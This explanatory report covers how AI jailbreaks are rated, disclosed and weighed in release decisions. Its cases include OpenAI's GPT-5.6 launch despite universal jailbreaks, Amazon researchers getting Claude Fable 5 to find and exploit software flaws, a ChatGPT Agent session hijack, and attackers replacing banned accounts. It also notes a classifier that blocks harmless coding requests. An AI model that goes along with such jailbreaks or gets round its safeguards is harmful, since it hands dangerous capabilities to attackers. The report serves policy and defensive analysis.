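A jailbreak's rating can fall over time, even though assessors may not use judgement to lower it, because each new assessment compares the jailbreak with newer tools. Every rating therefore needs a date. The rating also depends on which task the tester demonstrates. Showing only that a jailbroken model can find Log4Shell, a publicly known flaw, demonstrates no capability gain, but the same jailbreak might get the model to find an unknown flaw. Before accepting a score of zero for capability gain, the tester should try the jailbreak on the hardest prohibited task the model can do with its safeguards off.

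### Objections and later versions

Resilient Cyber mainly objects that a score for the technique leaves out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. CVSS scores had the same gap in software security, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced rules that based repair deadlines on them. The article also argues that a scale run by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility. It suggests a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that sets software security standards and is developing a broader score for AI vulnerabilities. The writer is a founding member of that project, but the point about ownership still holds.

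Anthropic's scale has no axis for duration, which is the more serious omission for testers of agentic tasks. Duration can affect the score only indirectly, for instance by raising the capability gain, so two jailbreaks could receive the same rating even if only one lasts through a 200-turn task. CNAS's competing scale has an axis for depth, which distinguishes jailbreaks that work in a single exchange, in a longer conversation or through long agentic work. Its other axes are universality, the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, and how many people can obtain it.

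Scales also differ in how they measure a jailbreak's breadth. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bounty programme for AI flaws, bases 40% of its ten-point score on the share of vendors and models that the jailbreak affects. A jailbreak that works on only one of five vendors and one of ten models can score at most 6.65, however dangerous it is. Anthropic counts tasks and targets instead, so it could rate the same jailbreak critical. 0DIN's approach suits someone deciding how widely to circulate a warning, while Anthropic's is more useful to the company that has to fix the model.

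Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale and want equivalents for other catastrophic risks, including biological and chemical weapons. They also want developers to publish their grading rubrics and let independent experts hear appeals. If a company overruled an expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the company would include it in published statistics. This would address the scoring bias that Anthropic's rule against lowering a level cannot correct.

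In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Its four components closely match Anthropic's axes, but it scores each from zero to three and groups them into severity and likelihood. Tom's Hardware reports that capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the result, and that a jailbreak rated zero may still be harmful but should be handled through ordinary policies and security ratings. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework before then. Anthropic had already begun using the term "critical severity" in its system cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. A scale from the Forum may reduce the number of competing standards, but companies would still control the scale used to rate jailbreaks of their own models.

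### Reporting a jailbreak from outside

A commissioned tester has a contact at the company and a confidentiality agreement, but other people who find a jailbreak often have no way to report it. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that, of 264 companies, 36% offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities of any kind and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

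In a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses* (2025), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI considered how to adapt software security practices to jailbreaks. Professional Security reports that they drew on the NCSC's existing toolkit for software flaws and on AISI's experience of testing safeguards and judging the Gray Swan competition. They discussed programmes that offer bounties and those that simply accept reports.

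According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the NCSC and AISI recommend that a disclosure programme define its scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success. Before opening the programme, the developer should review its safeguards and address known weaknesses. It should also make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique identifier. The agencies warn that sorting reports can take a lot of work and that a programme does not by itself make a model safer. They left open how to judge severity without knowing where a model will run, how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models, and how public such programmes should be.

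Developers have since answered the last question in different ways, sometimes within one company. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers must be accepted into Anthropic's closed bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they may not reveal even repaired jailbreaks without consent. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing but is open to anyone. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. OpenAI's bounties also require secrecy. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or have no such programme.

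In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the makers of Grok about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from acknowledging such reports, because a record that the company knew of a danger could help someone prove negligence. One unanswered email cannot establish this motive, but it shows why researchers want to be able to send reports to someone other than the developer.

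The two authors propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited time for repairs during which the reports would stay secret. Researchers could then publish a general account while withholding the prompts and harmful outputs. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into the center's process. It still depends on AI companies choosing to take part.

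### Where the comparison with software bugs fails

Some flaws in AI products are ordinary software bugs that developers can repair quickly. In 2025 CAISI combined two such flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent with a way of hijacking the agent. In certain conditions, this attack could take over a session and impersonate the user. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the attack worked about half the time and that OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.

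A jailbreak seldom has such a definite fix. The NCSC makes this point about prompt injection, a related problem in which outsiders hide instructions in material that a model reads. ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* explains that programmers can stop SQL injection, a common attack on databases, by strictly separating data from instructions, but language models do not distinguish between the two. In a jailbreak, the user writes the instructions openly, but the attack also exploits the model's judgement about text. Developers can retrain a classifier to change which texts it blocks, but they have no single faulty line of code to correct.

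An account of a repaired jailbreak may still help attackers develop variants, so researchers have reason to withhold the prompts for longer than they would withhold the details of a software bug. Once users have installed a software patch, a detailed account of the bug helps other programmers avoid it and gives attackers little to use against the patched program. Researchers can publish the jailbreak's severity, report date and repair time much sooner than the prompts.

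Unlike most software makers, AI developers can fix a model on their own servers for every user at once, without waiting for anyone to install an update. But the same jailbreak may work on a competitor's model. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs" in its comments on the GPT-5.5 case. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are harder to fix because their developers cannot update copies that other people are already running.

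## Using the findings to decide on release or withdrawal

A developer whose model has a confirmed jailbreak has to decide whether to release it anyway or, if it is already public, whether to withdraw it. The decision depends on how long an attacker would need to find a working method, how often detection and bans would interrupt its use, how quickly the developer could fix the vulnerability, and how much harm the unlocked capability could do. A developer might tolerate a jailbreak that takes an afternoon to find if it yields nothing that attackers can't already get, but reject one that takes a month to find if it unlocks an attack on a power grid and nobody would notice its use.

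### AISI's example safety case

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces a worked example of how to combine these factors, a safety case for an imaginary developer's assistant. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), three of them from AISI, set out the full case in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The developer has to show that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't add more than a fixed amount of expected harm. The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who each spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

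The developer first measures how much the safeguards slow people down. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and red-teamers try to get them answered. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards. Constant bans would disrupt the red-teamers' work, so they keep their accounts. Whenever an ordinary user would have been banned, the developer tells the red-teamer and adds time to that red-teamer's total. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

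An "uplift model" then turns the delay into an estimate of harm. Suppose a novice makes *Q* requests a day when no safeguards get in the way, so *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another *E*(*r*) days, then

*p*_safeguarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unprotected(*r*/*Q*),

where *p* is the chance of success after a given time. The novice can still reach the same chance of success, but later, and many will give up first. To get the expected harm, the developer averages the chance of success over how long people are willing to persist, then multiplies by the number of attempts a year and the damage from each success. The assistant's uplift is this figure minus the harm to expect if the assistant did not exist. (For that last case, the paper prints the success curve of the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.)

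The numbers in this example are invented. Each year 100 people attempt some harm, and each can make one request a day with an unprotected model. Tests show that evading the safeguards, including replacing banned accounts, adds two days per request, so a person gets only as much done in 90 days as they would in 30 with an unprotected model. The last column assumes a universal jailbreak that takes ten days to find and then works on every request.

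| Days before giving up | People | Success with no assistant | Unprotected assistant | Safeguards working | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 90 | 30 | 0% | 8% | 1% | 7% |
| 180 | 10 | 2% | 20% | 4% | 19% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.2 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 4.3 |

Suppose the developer will accept at most one additional success a year. The unprotected assistant adds 4.8, but with working safeguards it adds only 0.5, so the developer can release it. The universal jailbreak raises the figure to 4.1, which is above the limit. The ten-day search for the jailbreak is long, but the attacker does it only once, whereas without the jailbreak every request adds to the delay.

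The speed of repair now decides whether the assistant can stay on the market. If a universal jailbreak works for one month of the year, the average uplift is about 0.8 (0.5 × 11/12 + 4.1 × 1/12), which is within the limit of one success a year. If it works for two months, the average is 1.1, which is over the limit. To stay within it, the developer must keep the total time in which any universal jailbreak works to about seven weeks a year, whether that comes from one slow repair or several quick ones. The harm done by each success matters just as much. If it were twice what the developer had assumed, the limit would fall to half a success a year, and the uplift would reach that limit even with perfectly maintained safeguards.

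These averages assume that the risk jumps as soon as a jailbreak appears, but novices would still need weeks to use it. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, Clymer and colleagues found that the risk crossed the threshold three months after the safeguards suddenly and completely failed. The developer in their example therefore allows itself one month to respond. It adopts three policies: never release an assistant whose estimated risk is above the threshold, keep testing after release, and strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the risk gets too high. The tests after release include jailbreaks that the red team finds online or buys on black markets, as an attacker could.

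Finally, the developer assembles the evidence into an argument, which has to show that novices following the chosen route are the only serious danger, that the tests err on the side of caution, and that the safeguards will stay in place. The second claim depends on several others. For example, the red-teamers must be more competent than the novices and have no shares in the company, and the model must behave the same way in tests as in use. For many of the claims, the only evidence in the example is "expert assessment".

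Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say it suits harms that take days or weeks of interaction, and they leave faster ones as an open question. This seriously limits its use for cybersecurity, where an agent can finish an attack in hours and the attacker may not be a novice. The example can still help readers see what a developer has left out when it explains a release.

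### OpenAI releases GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, although AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. OpenAI says that all the private red-teamers' findings "were mitigated" by launch, but says only that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks AISI reported. AISI expected more red-teaming to find similar ones. OpenAI decided that the safeguards were sufficient after its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal report.

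OpenAI's public reasons mostly concern what a successful attacker could achieve. It judged that the models did not reach "Critical", the highest level in its risk framework, because they could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. Severe harm would take a chain of successful steps, with safeguards at each. OpenAI also found that the models were better at identifying and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so broad access would let defenders repair their systems first. It said this opportunity might narrow as models improve. As a precaution, it set Sol's cyber safeguards to block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models.

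Outside capability tests support part of this reasoning. Irregular gave Sol 197 challenges to find and exploit unknown flaws in current products. Sol solved 19, including some high-impact ones, but none of the nine hardest. GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe flaws. AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small, weakly secured company networks once it had access and was told to attack. A universal jailbreak would therefore probably not have led to the multi-billion-dollar bank intrusion in OpenAI's threat model, but it could have harmed many small firms. OpenAI says its safeguards should prevent that too, so the models' failure against hardened targets justifies only part of the decision.

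OpenAI did not publish several estimates that AISI's example would require, namely how long an attacker without inside information would need, how long a ban would delay them, and how quickly OpenAI can repair a new jailbreak. Repair speed is especially important if, as AISI predicts, similar jailbreaks keep appearing, because the developer must then count all the weeks in which one of them works.

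The US government had delayed the broad release. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first request of its kind before an American model's launch. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to a limited preview, which it described as voluntary. But DW reports that OpenAI said publicly that it didn't want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default.

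CAISI then tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing a source, that the administration gave a "green light" on 7 July. A White House official disputed that description, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The article doesn't specify whether CAISI tested the safeguards or only the model's capabilities, so there is no public basis for treating the launch as a government endorsement of OpenAI's repairs.

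### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive work. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

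On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m., the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

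Anthropic said the letter gave no specific national security concern, but officials explained their reasons elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

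Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, gave another account to Congress in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member of Congress asked who had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. He confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said it hadn't needed one.

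### What Amazon's researchers had shown

The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On the day of the order, Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, and called it a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic said the vulnerabilities it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known.

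In a longer account on 30 June, Anthropic reported that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8, found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration of the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no capability unique to Mythos and had only obtained responses to probably harmless requests within the safety margin.

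Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product and published the result. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, supports part of its account. She read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking questions that ordinary defenders would ask. She is more independent than Anthropic's staff, but according to The Decoder, Anthropic gave her the report and asked her to review it.

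Even if the comparison is entirely accurate, it covers only the tasks in the report. Finding flaws that Haiku could also exploit does little to show what the same prompts would get from Fable 5 on a harder codebase. The technique needs to be tested on work that only a Mythos-level model can do. Anthropic says the technique gave no access to Mythos-level capabilities but does not describe such a test, and the government published no evidence that the technique gave that access.

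### The return on 1 July

Senior technical staff from Anthropic arrived in Washington on 14 June, but two days later the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June the Commerce Department made the first concession, allowing a listed group of organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department's letter cited "significant progress", Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, and a finding by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that appropriate safeguards were in place.

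Anthropic also trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It says this classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a second letter dated 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

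Anthropic writes that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The 99% figure also comes from Anthropic. Lutnick said, in a statement quoted by the Miami Herald, that the government worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". This confirms the outcome, but not how strong CAISI thought the safeguards were.

If CAISI found the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, that is hard to reconcile with Kessler's suggestion that its assessment prompted the order. CAISI may have studied only the model's capabilities before 12 June and the safeguards afterwards. Or it may have thought that strong safeguards were not enough for so capable a model. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right because it doesn't include CAISI's findings.

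### Why the narrower jailbreak had the larger consequence

AISI's jailbreak findings on GPT-5.6 were much more serious than Amazon's on Fable 5. AISI found universal jailbreaks that kept working through long tasks, while Amazon's researchers showed one behaviour that weaker models may share. Yet OpenAI released GPT-5.6, and the government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market.

The official who spoke to Axios cited the difference between the models, which is a possible justification. If Fable 5 could do far more damage than GPT-5.6, even a small gap in its safeguards might deserve a stronger response. In the invented calculation above, doubling the damage from each success halved the number of successes the developer could accept. But this reasoning requires some evidence that the gap gave access to the dangerous capability, which Amazon's demonstration alone did not provide. The government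 also asked for limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later, which suggests that its concern extended beyond Mythos-level models.

Timing and cooperation probably mattered too. OpenAI learned of AISI's jailbreaks privately, so it could work on them before launch. It also accepted the government's request for a limited preview. Anthropic's model was already public, and the company thought withdrawing it was unjustified. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

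The Fable 5 case is a poor precedent for how a jailbreak finding alone affects a decision, because there were other disputes at the time. Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration over military uses of its models. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, after Anthropic had approved about 50 more organisations to use Mythos.

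### Releasing some capabilities to some people

Developers can also release a model while restricting its most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI does this for GPT-5.6 through its trusted access programme, which requires individuals to turn on stronger account security to keep access to OpenAI's most cyber-capable models. OpenAI also limited the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to selected users, and AISI's capability tests of Astra without its safeguards show why this restriction matters.

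Anthropic uses broad classifiers for a similar purpose. It released Fable 5 with a biology classifier that it knew blocked many harmless requests, then refined it over several weeks. Anthropic argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. This approach mainly burdens users whose work the classifier blocks, but the developer doesn't have to rely on a fine distinction before testing it.

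An attacker can still reach a restricted model's dangerous capability in two ways, and safeguard tests should cover both. The attacker can jailbreak the ordinary version, which may contain the same underlying model, or get a trusted account, for example with a false identity or a stolen password. A developer can also give access to a legitimate customer that turns out to be a security risk. According to the Washington Post report, US officials suspected one recipient of Mythos, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company at the government's request.

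### Competing standards for release

One argument for holding a model back while experts can still find universal jailbreaks within hours is that the developer knows its safeguards can fail. AISI jailbroke GPT-5.6 again after every round of repairs, which suggests that OpenAI had blocked individual methods without fixing the underlying weakness. After release, far more people than AISI employs can try to jailbreak a model, and no repair can undo an attack that has already happened. *AISN #75*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, says that if Fable 5's safeguards were easy to jailbreak, the model could pose foreseeable national security risks as large as those that could prompt governments to intervene in other technologies.

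This rule would be too strict if it applied to every model. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system covered by its 2025 Trends Report, including models that could do much less harm than today's. An outsider would also need more time than AISI's testers did. Anthropic's warning that a strict standard would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers was about withdrawing models over a narrow jailbreak. A rule that applied only to the most capable models, and only to universal jailbreaks that testers could find within a set number of hours, would stop far fewer releases.

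A second standard permits release if several layers of safeguards make misuse expensive and easy to detect. Its supporters can point out that no developer knows how to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that security workers benefit from better models immediately. Anthropic says it aimed to make any jailbreaks of Fable 5 either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to shut down successful attacks quickly. To help do this, it keeps customers' data for 30 days, which it says harms its relations with them. Banks similarly accept that some fraud will get through, provided they can spot it and limit the loss.

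The analogy holds only if the developer notices the misuse in time. A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may also hide the attack from later review, which may come too late anyway. To meet this standard, a developer should measure detection separately. It could ask testers with a working universal jailbreak to carry out long tasks from ordinary accounts, then report how many testers it caught, how far they had got in their tasks, and how soon they returned with new accounts.

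The third standard is uplift over other available models. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, withdrawing one model protects nobody and takes a useful tool from defenders. Moussouris argues that all AI models need to help defenders as Fable 5 did in Amazon's tests, or defence won't keep up with attack. This was also Anthropic's main argument for bringing the model back.

Anthropic judged Fable 5 against other models by the output that Amazon's researchers had obtained, while the official who defended the order judged it by the most that the underlying model could do. Anthropic's comparison is right once testers have established a jailbreak's limits. Until then, the official's comparison is safer, because nobody knows how much more the jailbreak might let users do with the model.

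Judging releases by uplift also allows risk to grow in small steps. Suppose each new model gives attackers 10% more help than the best existing one, and every developer treats 10% as acceptable. After seven releases, attackers would have nearly twice as much help (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95), although no single release looked dangerous. A fixed limit on total harm, like the threshold in AISI's example, avoids this if the developer keeps the same starting point for every release. A sensible rule would dismiss jailbreaks that provide no uplift and require evidence of detection and fast repair for the rest.

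### Who should decide

A developer has a strong interest in finding that its model meets whichever standard applies. When the government demanded that Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, the company had recently raised money at a $965 billion valuation and filed to go public. OpenAI made its own decision on GPT-5.6, and outsiders have seen only a summary of the report behind it. People who might suffer from an attack have no part in either company's decision. Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent, fair and clear statutory process based on technical facts.

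The order against Fable 5 had few of those qualities. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the order's legal basis novel and uncertain. The order relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, yet it applied to foreign nationals everywhere. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export of the technology, even though the user never receives the model. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the withdrawal of the controls a week later left the order's legality unresolved.

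Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing of new models and set up voluntary government access for up to 30 days before release. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take the voluntary route. A person familiar with the Fable 5 dispute called the result a "de-facto licensing regime".

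Since then, Anthropic has promised to give government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to share new safeguards so that others can test them. These promises would give officials better evidence, but they don't settle who decides or by what standard. A statute could set the acceptable level of harm, have independent testers report their findings, and require an agency to give reasons that a company or the public could challenge. It could also set a period for urgent tests and limit access to trusted users during that time. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic published its full comparison with weaker models on 30 June, the day the controls ended.
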